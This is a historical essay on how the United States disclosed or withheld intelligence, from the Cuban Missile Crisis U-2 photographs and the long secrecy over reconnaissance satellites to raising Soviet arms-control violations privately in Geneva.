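On the morning after Kennedy's speech, the British press was almost uniformly sceptical. Some papers mentioned the approaching American elections and earlier intelligence failures over Cuba. The American ambassador wanted the pictures shown on British television that night. CIA headquarters agreed on condition that Cooper remove the locations and describe the sites as typical without saying how many there were. Cooper briefed reporters as a "Department of Defense consultant".

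Soviet commanders did not know which of their missile sites the Americans had found. A full list would have shown them which sites had escaped notice and what to move before an air strike. Removing the locations from published photographs kept this information from them, but it also left newspaper readers with no way to check whether a picture came from Cuba.

Washington's instructions for Paris were stricter. Reporters could look at about half the pictures but could not copy them or take them out of the embassy. Kent trimmed the headings off the prints himself, removed the small inset map that marked each site on an outline of Cuba, and blotted out the remaining place names and numbers.

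On 24 October, before his briefing, Kent found one of the pictures on the front page of the *New York Herald Tribune*. Cooper had released the whole set in London the night before, although he had permission only to show them on television. He and embassy officials had reasoned that pictures already shown on television might as well go to the newspapers, and he told headquarters afterward. One Paris paper carried a picture that Kent did not have permission even to show. Kent telephoned Washington and got permission to hand out four photographs. An embassy employee taped them to the floor and photographed them with an ordinary camera so that the French papers would have pictures to print.

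Officials in London were not sure whether the Pentagon had given its own reporters copies of the pictures or had only shown them. The historian Elie Abel credits Kennedy with the decision to publish, after the British ambassador, Sir David Ormsby Gore, appealed to him on the evening of 23 October, but Kent points out that the pictures were already on British television that night. By either account, two embassies applied different rules to the same photographs on the same day, and the looser rule prevailed. The slip did little harm because Cooper had already removed the locations from the prints. Washington could not have taken that information back once it was published.

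André Fontaine, a leading writer at *Le Monde*, had questioned the evidence in print, noting that American intelligence sometimes made mistakes. Kent, introduced under a false name, offered to stop if Fontaine thought the pictures were fabricated. Fontaine said he believed them, because Fidel Castro had complained in a speech the day before about American aircraft violating Cuban airspace. Almost his only question was how high the plane had been flying, which Kent told him was secret. The Soviets must already have had a good idea of the altitude, though, because they had brought down a U-2 over their own territory in 1960.

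### Stevenson's four requests

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, asked for an emergency meeting of the Security Council and spoke there on 23 October. The text is in the Modern History Sourcebook's *Cuban Missile Crisis Debate, 1962*. The same day, he and his colleague John McCloy told Washington that they did not have enough information to make a convincing case. John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded their four requests in a memorandum that the State Department later published as *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*. They wanted a large map showing the locations of a few sites, dated pictures of construction, and some indication of all the sites, though not necessarily their number. They also wanted a U-2 picture of a missile site in the Soviet Union, taken before 1 May 1960, to show that the Cuban sites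 looked the same.

McCone approved the first three requests and refused the fourth. The memorandum gives no reason, but several are plausible. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow 2001) reports that the United States had barred U-2s from Soviet territory after the 1960 shootdown. Displaying an old picture from those flights would have made their results public and reminded the Council that the United States had also been violating borders. It would also have led people to ask how the Americans had watched Soviet missile sites since then, which they had done with satellites that Washington still kept secret. There may also have been no good match to show, since Lundahl had told Kennedy a week earlier that his staff had seen nothing comparable.

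The same meeting ordered six low-level flights over Cuba at once, and McCone wanted Stevenson to get any prints that were more convincing. Low-altitude pictures showed trucks, tents and launch equipment that an untrained person could recognise. They gave away little about American technology, because anyone on the ground could see the jets that took them. By 26 October the administration had also chosen one for a leaflet it planned to drop over Cuba.

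That day Kennedy remarked that the Soviets might hide the missiles quickly, and McCone began to answer that there was evidence they were already doing so. The Soviets had started concealing them within days of the disclosure, as they would have if the evidence had come from any other source. But the interpreters now knew where to look, and the aircraft could return.

### The exchange with Zorin

On 25 October Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador and the Council's president that month, suggested that Washington had no proof. Stevenson asked him, yes or no, whether he denied that the USSR had placed missiles in Cuba, and Zorin answered that he was not in a court of law (transcribed on the speech website Speakola as *Do you Ambassador Zorin deny that the USSR has placed ... missiles*). Stevenson then had aides set up an easel.

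Adlai Stevenson's first exhibit at the UN Security Council showed one area near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on three dates. In late August it was open countryside. A picture taken the previous week showed a few tents and vehicles, and one taken twenty-four hours later showed seven missile trailers and four launchers. Even viewers who could not recognize a missile trailer could see that a lot of equipment had arrived in one day. A map showed the exact location, although two days earlier in Paris, Sherman Kent of the CIA had been cutting such maps off the prints.

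Stevenson had no Soviet site to compare with the Cuban ones, so he said the missiles were identical to those the Soviet army had displayed in Moscow parades. Because the Soviet government had chosen to show those missiles publicly, the comparison exposed no source. He presented each site as one example of a larger programme and never gave a total. He also admitted that no warheads were visible at the intermediate-range site he showed.

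When Zorin mocked the photographs, Stevenson suggested that Cuba let a United Nations team visit the sites and said the United States could direct it to the right places. Admiral Hall had answered a similar charge of forgery in the 1920s by offering to repeat his codebreaking in front of an American lawyer. Stevenson could answer without explaining anything about cameras or interpreters, because others could still inspect what the photographs showed. Castro never let such a team in, but his refusal helped the American case.

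In *Telegram from the Soviet representative to the United Nations* (1962), a secret cable to Moscow that evening, Zorin wrote that he had ridiculed the photographs, which he said American intelligence had fabricated. He also claimed that Stevenson's "propaganda" had won no support from other members. Zorin had reason to report success to his superiors, but he was right that the exhibits produced no decision. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) and Ghana proposed suspending the meeting to allow negotiations, and the Council agreed without voting on any resolution.

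### What stayed secret

The United States and Britain also had a human source, Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. Harrington (2022) notes in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* that the world learned only later that the two governments were relying on him as well as on photographs. Information from such a source could help analysts decide what a trailer or a tent was for. Analysts could use it without revealing it, because the photograph made sense as evidence without it.

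Kennedy could therefore publish the photographs and conceal Penkovsky's role. If the case had rested on Penkovsky's word, Kennedy would have had to choose between making it publicly and protecting him. Soviet security officers arrested Penkovsky on 22 October, the day before Cooper released the photographs, so their release cannot have exposed him. The Soviet Union executed him the following year, which shows what publishing a person's information can put at risk. In the public version of Kent's article, censors deleted most of the passage that follows his remark that the interpreters could recognise what amateurs could not.

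The administration also hid that its own limits on U-2 flights over Cuba had helped delay the discovery of the ballistic missiles. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) shows that these limits lasted five weeks from 10 September. Rusk and Bundy feared an international uproar if the new anti-aircraft missiles shot down a plane, so flights kept to the coast or crossed small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also cancelled any mission with a forecast of more than 25 per cent cloud, in a season of storms. Missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September, but photo interpreters did not find it until almost a month later.

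At the meeting on 23 October, Robert Kennedy reported that people were asking why the government had not known sooner. The group agreed to say that the Soviets had built the sites very fast. That was part of the explanation, but it left out the restrictions on reconnaissance flights. Stevenson's dated pictures could have given a careful viewer a hint, since those of San Cristóbal skipped from late August to mid-October. Holland found that, for a time, officials worried more about exposure of this gap in the photographs than about their secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. Moscow already knew about that promise and could work out much about the gap from its own radar, so the secrecy mainly kept American voters and allied governments uninformed.

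### Why people believed it

Kent thought the photographs persuaded people mostly because they trusted whoever explained them. He concluded that so many had never before taken so much "on the say-so of so few". An amateur could recognise aircraft, and someone used to such pictures could recognise the star-shaped layout of an anti-aircraft site, but hardly anyone except a trained interpreter could identify the missiles. The interpreters convinced Lundahl, who convinced Kennedy, who convinced his allies. The public saw only a blurred television image or a newspaper copy of a copy. Kent joked that even the best interpreter in France might not have been able to read the one in *Le Figaro*.

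His account of Macmillan and de Gaulle supports his argument, but the less powerful viewers fit it less well. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, had suspected Kennedy of passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons. He changed his mind after an hour and a half with Cooper and the pictures, and was visibly shaken. British reporters were hostile before the briefing and friendly after it. They could not read the photographs much better than Macmillan, but they seem to have wanted the government to take the risk of showing something that others could examine. Fontaine had more than one reason for dropping his doubts. In *Le Monde* he cited the belief of the British government and press, and Castro's complaint.

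Kent conceded that nobody could know how many readers thought they were being deceived. He knew only that these readers caused no political trouble. That is a weak test of whether the public believed the evidence, because allied publics had other reasons to support Kennedy, and Kent's informants were mostly officials who already trusted Washington.

Castro's complaint that American overflights violated Cuban airspace was unusually lucky for the United States, because it confirmed that American aircraft had been where the photographs indicated. An accuser normally has to prove where and how a photograph was taken, and the accused government can simply deny that the flight happened.

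Publication also risked little from the start. The Soviets had known about the U-2 since 1960 and had installed missiles in Cuba that could shoot it down. From a picture showing three-foot detail from 20 kilometres up, they could use the formula for ground resolution to infer only that the lens was more than about a centimetre wide. The U-2's pictures remained useful after publication because the sites were in the open and the Soviets could not move them all. The missile that destroyed a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October came from a battery that the Soviets had installed before the disclosure. The expected loss from exposing the source was therefore close to zero, while the gain from a correction involved nuclear weapons within range of Washington.

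It is harder to say whether publishing the photographs led to the removal of the missiles. Publication helped bring allies and the public behind the blockade, but the photographs alone did not persuade Khrushchev. When he agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he faced the blockade and a possible invasion, and he had Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba and secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

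Few accusers have as much help as the United States had in 1962. India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests were partly underground, and the Soviet telegrams that Britain read in 1927 were useful only while Moscow did not know Britain was reading them. A government with one photograph of a closed building, or one informant inside it, cannot send a jet back the next morning for a better picture. The accused government also does not usually confirm the charge, as Khrushchev did when he ordered the missiles dismantled six days after Kennedy's accusation. Secretary of State Colin Powell's 2003 presentation on Iraq to the UN Security Council received no such confirmation.

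## Why did the United States hide its satellites, and why did it admit them?

When Kennedy published the U-2 photographs of Cuba in 1962, he said nothing about the satellites that had taken over the aircraft's work above the Soviet Union. The first successful one flew in August 1960 under CORONA, a programme the CIA disguised as a scientific project. After a day in orbit, it dropped its film back to Earth in a capsule. In *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, a collection of declassified papers, Richelson (2007) reports that this mission produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights. The United States did not admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

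### Why Kennedy chose silence

President Dwight Eisenhower had kept only part of the satellite reconnaissance work secret. The Air Force openly acknowledged its own satellite project, SAMOS, and in April 1961 the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory still listed "Satellite Reconnaissance" (Richelson 2008, *Out of the Black*). Kennedy's officials ended this openness. In September 1961 they created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to run the satellite programmes of the CIA and the Air Force, and kept even its name secret. The following March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric signed a directive that classified the details of every military space programme. Hiding only some launches would have shown Soviet intelligence which ones mattered.

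The administration did not expect to keep the satellites secret from Moscow. Kennedy worried that if the United States openly admitted photographing the Soviet Union from space, Soviet leaders might feel obliged to attack the satellites, as they had already shot down a U-2. As long as nobody mentioned the satellites, the Soviets could overlook them without embarrassment. A 1960 American intelligence estimate had predicted that acknowledgement would force the Soviets to react.

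Richard Leghorn, whose company built the CORONA camera, had argued against secrecy in 1959 because he thought it made the satellites look like espionage and therefore harder to defend. Some of Kennedy's advisers also warned that Moscow could more easily portray a covert programme as illegitimate.

Later events did not settle the argument. Soviet protests against "space espionage" faded once the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. It tested anti-satellite weapons but is not known to have attacked an American satellite. American silence may have helped, but the Soviet Union also risked losing its own satellites if it attacked.

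### A conclusion without a source

In the autumn of 1961 the Kennedy administration used satellite intelligence in public without mentioning satellites. Khrushchev had boasted for years about his long-range missiles, and many Americans, including Kennedy during his election campaign, had believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By September it had cut the estimate to 10 to 25, mainly because of CORONA photographs.

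Gilpatric announced the conclusion on 21 October in a speech to the Business Council, a group of company heads meeting in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He gave no count of Soviet missiles and did not explain how he knew. He said only that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

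Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had, so he could tell that Gilpatric was right and that the Americans had some reliable way of counting, but not which sites they had found. The businessmen had to take the claim on trust, but this mattered less than it would have if Gilpatric had been accusing Moscow of breaking a treaty.

The speech may still have done harm. Some historians think that the public exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. If so, the harm came from disclosing the conclusion, and protecting the source more carefully would not have prevented it.

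### Treaties that officials could not explain

Satellites made arms control possible because they let the United States count Soviet missiles without Soviet permission. *Arms control and satellites*, a 2022 article in The Space Review by the space historian Dwayne Day, reports that by 1968 analysts were confident enough to state that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA satellites would have photographed any. According to a history in CIA files, officials preparing for talks with Moscow that year allowed the press to be told only that Washington would "place maximum reliance on national means of verification".

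In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed that the two countries use an open satellite system built only to verify treaties. If a secret satellite spotted a violation, the government could challenge it using evidence from the open one. Nobody adopted the plan, although commercial satellites later made something similar possible.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972, consisting of the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. At a classified ceremony soon afterwards, CIA director Richard Helms called the photographic satellite the primary means of verifying them. In public, officials could speak only of "national technical means", so a senator who asked in open session how the government would catch a Soviet violation could not get a direct answer.

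### Laird and Kissinger, 1972

Five senior Pentagon officials, including Tucker and the NRO's director, John McLucas, advised Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird to say nothing about the satellites. They argued in *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance* that an admission would win no votes for SALT, since everyone concerned either knew or assumed that the satellites existed. They thought official confirmation could do harm, because the Soviet military and security services might press their leaders to hide more or to develop weapons against satellites.

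They also doubted that officials could admit the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance without being drawn into discussing "facts about" it, such as how much the cameras could see. Some of their colleagues feared that after the first admission "the wound will not heal".

Their argument was partly legal. The ABM Treaty protected national technical means that operated in line with generally recognised principles of international law, but no rule settled whether one state could photograph another from orbit. If an admission led other governments to declare the practice illegal, the United States could lose the treaty's protection for the satellites it used to check compliance.

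Supporters of an early admission said it would prepare the world to accept later American charges of Soviet cheating. Tucker and colleagues replied that the government could raise a charge privately in the Standing Consultative Commission and admit the satellites later if it had to go public. Waiting would also avoid showing Moscow where it could cheat unseen. But a government that waited would have to persuade people that its satellites were reliable while using their evidence to accuse another state.

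Against their advice, Laird recommended admission on 8 June. He argued that the satellites were widely known and that acknowledging them would make it credible to say that America could verify the agreements without inspections. The NRO's *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972) records that the State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency agreed with him. President Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, strongly disagreed, as did two of the main aides to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Kissinger decided within days to keep the secret.

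The NRO staff did not know his reasons, but guessed that he thought disclosure would not help ratification and that he was worried about how other countries would react. Despite the secrecy, the Senate approved the ABM Treaty in August by 88 votes to 2.

The White House had meanwhile come close to revealing the secret. Nixon's letter sending the agreements to Congress said that the treaty would prohibit, for example, interference with a satellite "used for verification". When the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked about this, Kissinger's staff told them to treat the satellite as hypothetical. In *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* (1972), Helms quoted the sentence to the heads of the intelligence agencies and told them the old rules still applied.

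### Colby and Schlesinger, 1974

William Colby, who became director of the CIA in 1973, raised the question again at a meeting of the agency heads in July 1974. By then the existence of photographic satellites was classified as an ordinary Secret, so officials could discuss it without special clearance. According to notes in the NRO's *USIB Meeting on Release of "Fact Of"* (1974), Colby thought it made no sense for an open society to keep a secret that everyone knew, and he wanted to stop "holding the fig leaf".

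General Lew Allen, the director of the National Security Agency, gave the most influential reply. He thought the policy was valuable because it stopped people from talking, even if the satellites' existence was no longer secret. Contractors, launch crews and procurement offices far from Washington could follow a simple rule of silence. If the government made an exception, they would have to judge for themselves what else they could discuss.

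Allen was more worried about the satellites that intercepted radio signals, which the Soviets could encrypt or stop sending. He feared that admitting to satellite photography would make the signals satellites harder to protect. He conceded that the policy looked silly, but he said it worked.

Vice Admiral Vincent de Poix, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, favoured admitting that the satellites existed because the government might then be able to publish their pictures. Minutes in the United States Intelligence Board's *Modification of Security Classification* (1974) show that he had possible Soviet violations of SALT in mind. Colby was proposing to admit only the satellites' existence, which would not by itself prove any violation.

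The State Department and the arms control agency had supported admitting the satellites in 1972 but opposed it in 1974. State found it easier to debate space law at the United Nations without discussing American spy satellites. Both agencies may also have changed sides because the administration had no contested arms treaty to get through the Senate in 1974. State's representative privately told an NRO officer that he disagreed with the position he had orders to present.

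Colby wrote to Kissinger in August that officials facing questions about verification had to either break the security rules or seem evasive. The next day James Schlesinger, now secretary of defense, replied that the government had little to gain and much to lose by admitting it used satellites. Wilson (1974) reported in *DCI Proposal to Declassify "the fact of" Satellite Photographic Reconnaissance* that a working group reached the same conclusion in November, in almost the same words. George Bush, who followed Colby at the CIA, prepared a draft recommending admission in 1976, but the government still had not admitted the satellites when he left.

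### Vance and Warnke, 1978

By 1978 President Jimmy Carter was negotiating SALT II, and its opponents said the Soviets had cheated on SALT I. Officials answering them still had to say "national technical means" instead of "satellites", and they feared that people who did not know the phrase would think the administration was hiding a weak case.

A White House options paper, circulated at the end of August, listed the times that prominent people had already mentioned the satellites. President Lyndon Johnson had done so in an impromptu remark in Tennessee in the 1960s, and Secretary of State William Rogers in 1972. Colby had discussed satellite photography in a memoir that the CIA approved, and Carter had mentioned it on a radio phone-in programme in 1977.

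Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, were the firmest supporters of admitting to the satellites, according to Richelson's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (2007). They hoped to reassure people who, in the words of Vance's deputy, Warren Christopher, "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating".

The CIA had doubts about reassuring them this way. In *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives*, his comments on the options paper, Blake (1978) called an admission without pictures "an empty shell" that would convince no doubters. He also warned that pictures could help the Soviets hide things better.

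The options paper listed arguments for and against releasing satellite pictures. They would make verification more believable, and the government could also use them in diplomacy or to help find oil and minerals. But each picture would reveal something about the camera and might prompt other states to conceal more. Pictures of airfields and missile sites would alarm smaller countries that had not thought of themselves as targets. The Soviets tolerated photography from orbit as a means of checking treaties but might object to seeing the results in newspapers. Once the government began publishing current pictures, it would find it hard to stop.

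By late September the State Department had decided that releasing pictures needed much more study. The committee handling space policy agreed that the government should admit it had the satellites but did not agree on whether to publish their pictures. On 21 September Carter approved the admission and kept the pictures secret.

Officials then planned how to inform Moscow, the allies and Congress, and drafted answers to 31 questions that reporters might ask. Only one Pentagon office could give those answers. The NRO reminded its staff that the change did not cover them, since the NRO itself was "still not officially admissible" (*Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance*, 1978).

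In a speech at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida on 1 October, Carter called photographic satellites "an important stabilizing factor in world affairs" because they monitored arms control agreements, and said the United States would continue to develop them. Stansfield Turner, his CIA director, had advised him not to point out that he was changing the policy, in case doing so provoked the public or foreign intelligence services.

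### The Kampiles trial

Turner had also worried about the timing because of an espionage case. William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, had stolen a technical manual for the KH-11, the newest American photographic satellite, and sold it to a Soviet official in Athens for $3,000. The FBI arrested him in August 1978. To convict him, prosecutors had to show in open court that the manual was a valuable secret. According to the White House options paper, this might force the government to admit that the satellites existed and reveal details of what they could do.

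Turner suggested making the admission during a trial instead of just before one, but the Justice Department did not share his concern. In November a jury convicted Kampiles, who received a 40-year sentence. The court kept even a censored copy of the manual from the press, according to a 1980 article in the naval journal *Proceedings*, preserved in the CIA's files.

A few days after the verdict, officials told a Washington Post reporter about the damage (Wilson 1978, *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*). They said the Soviets had mistaken the KH-11 for a satellite that took no photographs, and so had not hidden weapons when it passed over, but had apparently begun to do so after reading the manual. The mistake was plausible, because earlier photographic satellites dropped film capsules, while the KH-11 sent its pictures by radio. But the officials were unnamed and had reason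 to emphasise the harm, and the *Proceedings* article suggested that the story was deliberate misinformation.

If the story was true, the Soviets learned from the manual that this satellite took photographs, which Carter had kept out of his speech. They already knew that the United States had photographic satellites, but without knowing that this was one of them, they could not tell when to cover their equipment.

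### What the admission achieved

The State Department collected reactions from Congress, the public, the Soviet Union, allies and the United Nations within two weeks. Robert Rosenberg of the White House staff judged them very good compared with what the opponents had forecast. In November the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) reported no adverse reaction, according to Richelson. But the agency noted that, as it had predicted, the admission had not relieved public concern about SALT.

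Six weeks is too short to test Allen's warning that security would slowly wear away. The State Department had supported the decision it was assessing, and the CIA had an interest in showing that its doubts were sound. Yet both found no harm, which the CIA had less reason to report than the State Department did.

The admission failed to reassure people because critics of SALT II mostly doubted that the satellites could detect enough, or that a president would act on what they detected. In early 1979 the Iranian revolution deprived the United States of listening posts that had tracked Soviet missile tests, and the debate shifted to missile telemetry, which cameras could not record. Carter could not discuss the satellites that collected signals. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to stop work on SALT II, and it never voted on the treaty.

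### Old secrets, released slowly

Allen was right that one admission would lead to others, though they came slowly. In a 1987 revision of its space policy, the Reagan administration acknowledged that American satellites could deliver pictures in near real time. Moscow could have learned this nine years earlier from the stolen manual. The NRO's existence stayed secret until September 1992. In a 1991 magazine article, Turner, by then retired, had to invent a name for it because the real one was still classified.

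The government admitted around late 1995 that it collected signals from space, and President Bill Clinton's space policy repeated the admission in September 1996. The State Department had worried about the reaction in Australia, Britain and Germany, which hosted the ground stations. The NRO began acknowledging its launches in December 1996, since amateur observers could usually identify them. Its officials had concluded that keeping such an obvious secret cost money and weakened respect for real secrets.

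None of these admissions included a picture. In February 1995 Clinton ordered the release of photographs from CORONA and two smaller programmes of the 1960s, whose cameras the NRO had already retired. CORONA's last cameras had a ground resolution of about six feet (1.8 metres). *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) reports that officials had considered opening the programme in 1972 to show that they could check compliance with the new SALT treaty. They had prepared a film about it, which the public did not see until 1995. Historians and scientists could use the photographs by then, but the release came too late to convince the public that SALT could be checked.

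The government took longer to declassify its sharper cameras. GAMBIT satellites photographed small areas in fine detail until 1984, and HEXAGON satellites photographed wide areas until the mid-1980s. Keith Hall, the NRO's director, proposed declassifying both in 1997. Others objected because the best pictures were sharper than any available from commercial satellites, and some wanted to withhold images of Israel. In 2002 the government released pictures from the first GAMBIT camera, except those of Israel, and from HEXAGON's mapping camera. The NRO released detailed histories of both programmes in September 2011 and versions with significant imagery that December.

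In July 2012 the NRO released histories and documents on QUILL, a radar satellite that flew once, in 1964. By then, the gap between the end of a satellite programme and its release had ranged from 22 years for HEXAGON's mapping camera to 48 years for QUILL. Early in 2026 the NRO acknowledged JUMPSEAT, a series of signals satellites first launched in 1971 and reportedly in use until 2006. In 2022 The Space Review had published the date of the first launch. The NRO described the satellites' general purpose but did not publish the signals they had collected.

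A government can release pictures from a retired satellite with little risk, because the other side can no longer use them to hide from that satellite. Some risk remains if a newer camera works in a similar way. But these pictures are of little use against a current violator, since they show sites as they were decades ago. To prove an ongoing violation, the government needs pictures from its working satellites.

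### The Morison leak

The first widely published pictures from the KH-11 satellite came from a leak. Samuel Loring Morison, a civilian analyst in American naval intelligence, cut the secrecy markings off three of them and sent them to the British magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly*, which printed them in August 1984. They showed a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction at a shipyard on the Black Sea. A jury convicted Morison of espionage and theft in 1985, and he received a two-year sentence. President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

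The carrier broke no treaty, but the pictures were clear enough for magazine readers to recognise a large ship in pieces without an expert's help. The prosecution argued that the pictures would help Soviet specialists judge what the camera could see. A former CIA official reportedly testified for the defence that they did no harm, because Kampiles had already sold Moscow the manual. If so, the leak added little, although a picture can show how well a satellite performs in practice, which its manual may not.

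At the time, the Reagan administration was publishing an annual booklet on Soviet weapons, *Soviet Military Power*. The administration had satellite photographs of many of the weapons but illustrated the booklet largely with paintings.

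## How can a violation be raised without publishing the intelligence?

While the Reagan administration was illustrating its booklet with paintings, its officials were also raising suspected Soviet violations in private, where they needed pictures less. A government can raise a violation without publishing the intelligence by using a commission that the treaty provides for, protesting directly to the other government, or briefing legislators and allies behind closed doors. It can also publish its conclusion and keep the evidence in a secret annex.

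### The commission in Geneva

The Standing Consultative Commission, the ABM Treaty's forum for compliance questions, also covered the SALT I limits on offensive missiles. The two governments set it up in December 1972, and it first met in May 1973. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. They could discuss breaches and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a commissioner could ask about an unclear activity without alleging a violation. Its regulations kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

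Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, described the commission's work at a secret hearing in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published an edited transcript six weeks later as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The president decided which questions to raise, and a senior intelligence officer on the delegation advised the commissioner on protecting sources. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect a source had stopped the United States from raising and defending a complaint.

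Raising a suspicion privately helped most when the suspicion was wrong. In 1973 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile sites. If they were for missiles, they violated the SALT I freeze on new launchers. Soviet delegates said they were hardened control posts. After two more years of talks and more intelligence, the United States accepted this explanation and closed the matter in early 1977. A public accusation in 1973 would have been false, and Washington would have had to withdraw or defend it.

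The commission also handled a real breach. Under procedures agreed in 1974, each side had four months to dismantle old missile launchers after a submarine carrying their replacements began sea trials. The Soviets fell behind on about 41 launchers. They admitted it before the Americans could bring it up and promised to send no more such submarines to sea until they had caught up, which they eventually did. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of.

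Graybeal thought the most delicate case was the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. American officials suspected that the Soviets had tested it against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty forbade. Senator John Glenn said at the hearing that the Soviets stopped after the United States complained. Graybeal cited the case as proof that the commission could deal with a sensitive matter without exposing sources. He said that concerns about sources largely determined how the Americans raised an issue, but censors removed the passage that followed, so the transcript doesn't show how they did it.

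Robert Buchheim, his successor, told the senators that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice or later information had removed the concern. Both men were judging their own work, but their explanation is plausible. Buchheim thought the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to hearing it in public.

Even a private question can show the other side what a state has failed to find out. In 1985 American officials were debating whether to ask again about Soviet use of buildings at former missile sites. The American commissioner at the time advised against it because he feared that repeating the concern might "unnecessarily reveal US uncertainties", according to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a secret paper prepared for the commission's twenty-ninth session.

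### Protests, briefings and annexes

Direct protest can work faster than a commission if the accuser has leverage. In 1975 the United States learned that South Korea was moving towards a nuclear weapon. According to Carnegie and Carson, American officials avoided criticising an ally in public, but quietly consulted the countries that might sell it nuclear technology. The officials threatened to cut $225 million in annual military aid, and tied loans for South Korea's nuclear industry to ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also authorised leaks to the press. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant that could have produced plutonium, and by that December it had suspended the weapons programme.

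Washington hardly needed to prove its case to South Korea, which depended on the United States for its defence, but it had no such leverage over Moscow. During the SALT I years, Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also discussed compliance through a private "back channel". Graybeal wanted such contacts to reinforce the commission, not replace it.

Closed briefings let a government show more than it can publish to people whose support it needs. By 1979 American officials were informing six congressional committees of the understandings reached in Geneva, and the senators at the hearing had a top secret history of every complaint. Senator Charles Percy said that because they could not share what they had read, they had to form a judgement and "try to convince our constituents that we are convinced".

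Four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson had used leaked CIA documents to accuse the Soviets of exceeding a limit of 740 submarine missile launchers. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that Anderson had misread the documents. The Soviets had put 23 launchers to sea above the limit, but they had already begun dismantling 34 older ones to compensate, as the rules required. The Americans had estimated six above the limit, and the CIA later confirmed the Soviet figure of 23. Anderson's readers could not have checked any of this, because the dismantling procedures were secret at Moscow's request.

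A government can also make the accusation public and keep the supporting detail secret. From 1984 the Reagan administration reported Soviet violations to Congress in public and secret versions. Readers of the public version learned that the government "judges" something to be a violation, and readers with clearances could examine the reasons. But a reader can leak the secret version. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985), published in the *Washington Times* in August, described the contents of the secret 1984 report, including what the two sides had said to each other in Geneva about encrypted telemetry.

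### Which telemetry did the treaty protect?

A Soviet missile on a test flight transmitted about fifty channels of data, called telemetry, to its engineers at once. For years Washington forbade its SALT II negotiators to mention telemetry because the word hinted at what American listening stations collected. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a Soviet negotiator was the first to mention it.

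The two sides then agreed that either could encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This barred them from encrypting the data needed to work out throw-weight, but the Soviets argued that it left them free to encrypt data about accuracy.

The two kinds of data were hard to separate in practice. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reports that an American official said a missile's range, throw-weight and launch weight would be hard to calculate without data on fuel flow. The Soviets encrypted with one-time codes, so the Americans could not check whether a coded channel held data they were entitled to.

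Washington could have listed the channels it needed the Soviets to leave unencrypted, but the list would have revealed what American intelligence could collect. Suppose it had named eight of fifty. Moscow would have learned that American stations could receive and interpret those eight, and that analysts could do without the other 42, which the treaty would then have allowed the Soviets to encrypt. If the list had omitted a channel that plainly bore on throw-weight, Soviet engineers would have wondered whether the Americans could not read it or had some other way to get the answer. Washington could have padded the list with channels it did not need, but only a list of all fifty would have revealed nothing, and that would have amounted to a complete ban on encryption. According to the Post, the Americans did not propose a complete ban during the talks mainly because their negotiators thought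 the Soviets would never accept it.

Accounts differ on who refused to be specific. General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and opposed the treaty, blamed the Soviets in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He called the December 1978 formula a "Catch 22", saying the Soviets promised not to encrypt anything the treaty's provisions covered and then kept out the provisions the Americans wanted. He also remembered the Americans demanding no encryption at all, which the Post's account contradicts.

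On the narrower question of which channels were needed for verification, the documents suggest that Washington withheld the answer. The 1985 decision paper states that the Soviets had asked the United States to designate those channels, and that it had so far "been unwilling to provide those parameters". In Gertz's account of the secret 1984 report, the Soviets instead asked what the Americans could not pick up, and the United States refused because an answer would have shown the limits of its collection. Graybeal had defended the same vagueness in 1979, telling senators that the United States had been smart not to define which telemetry mattered, both to protect sources and to keep its freedom to object.

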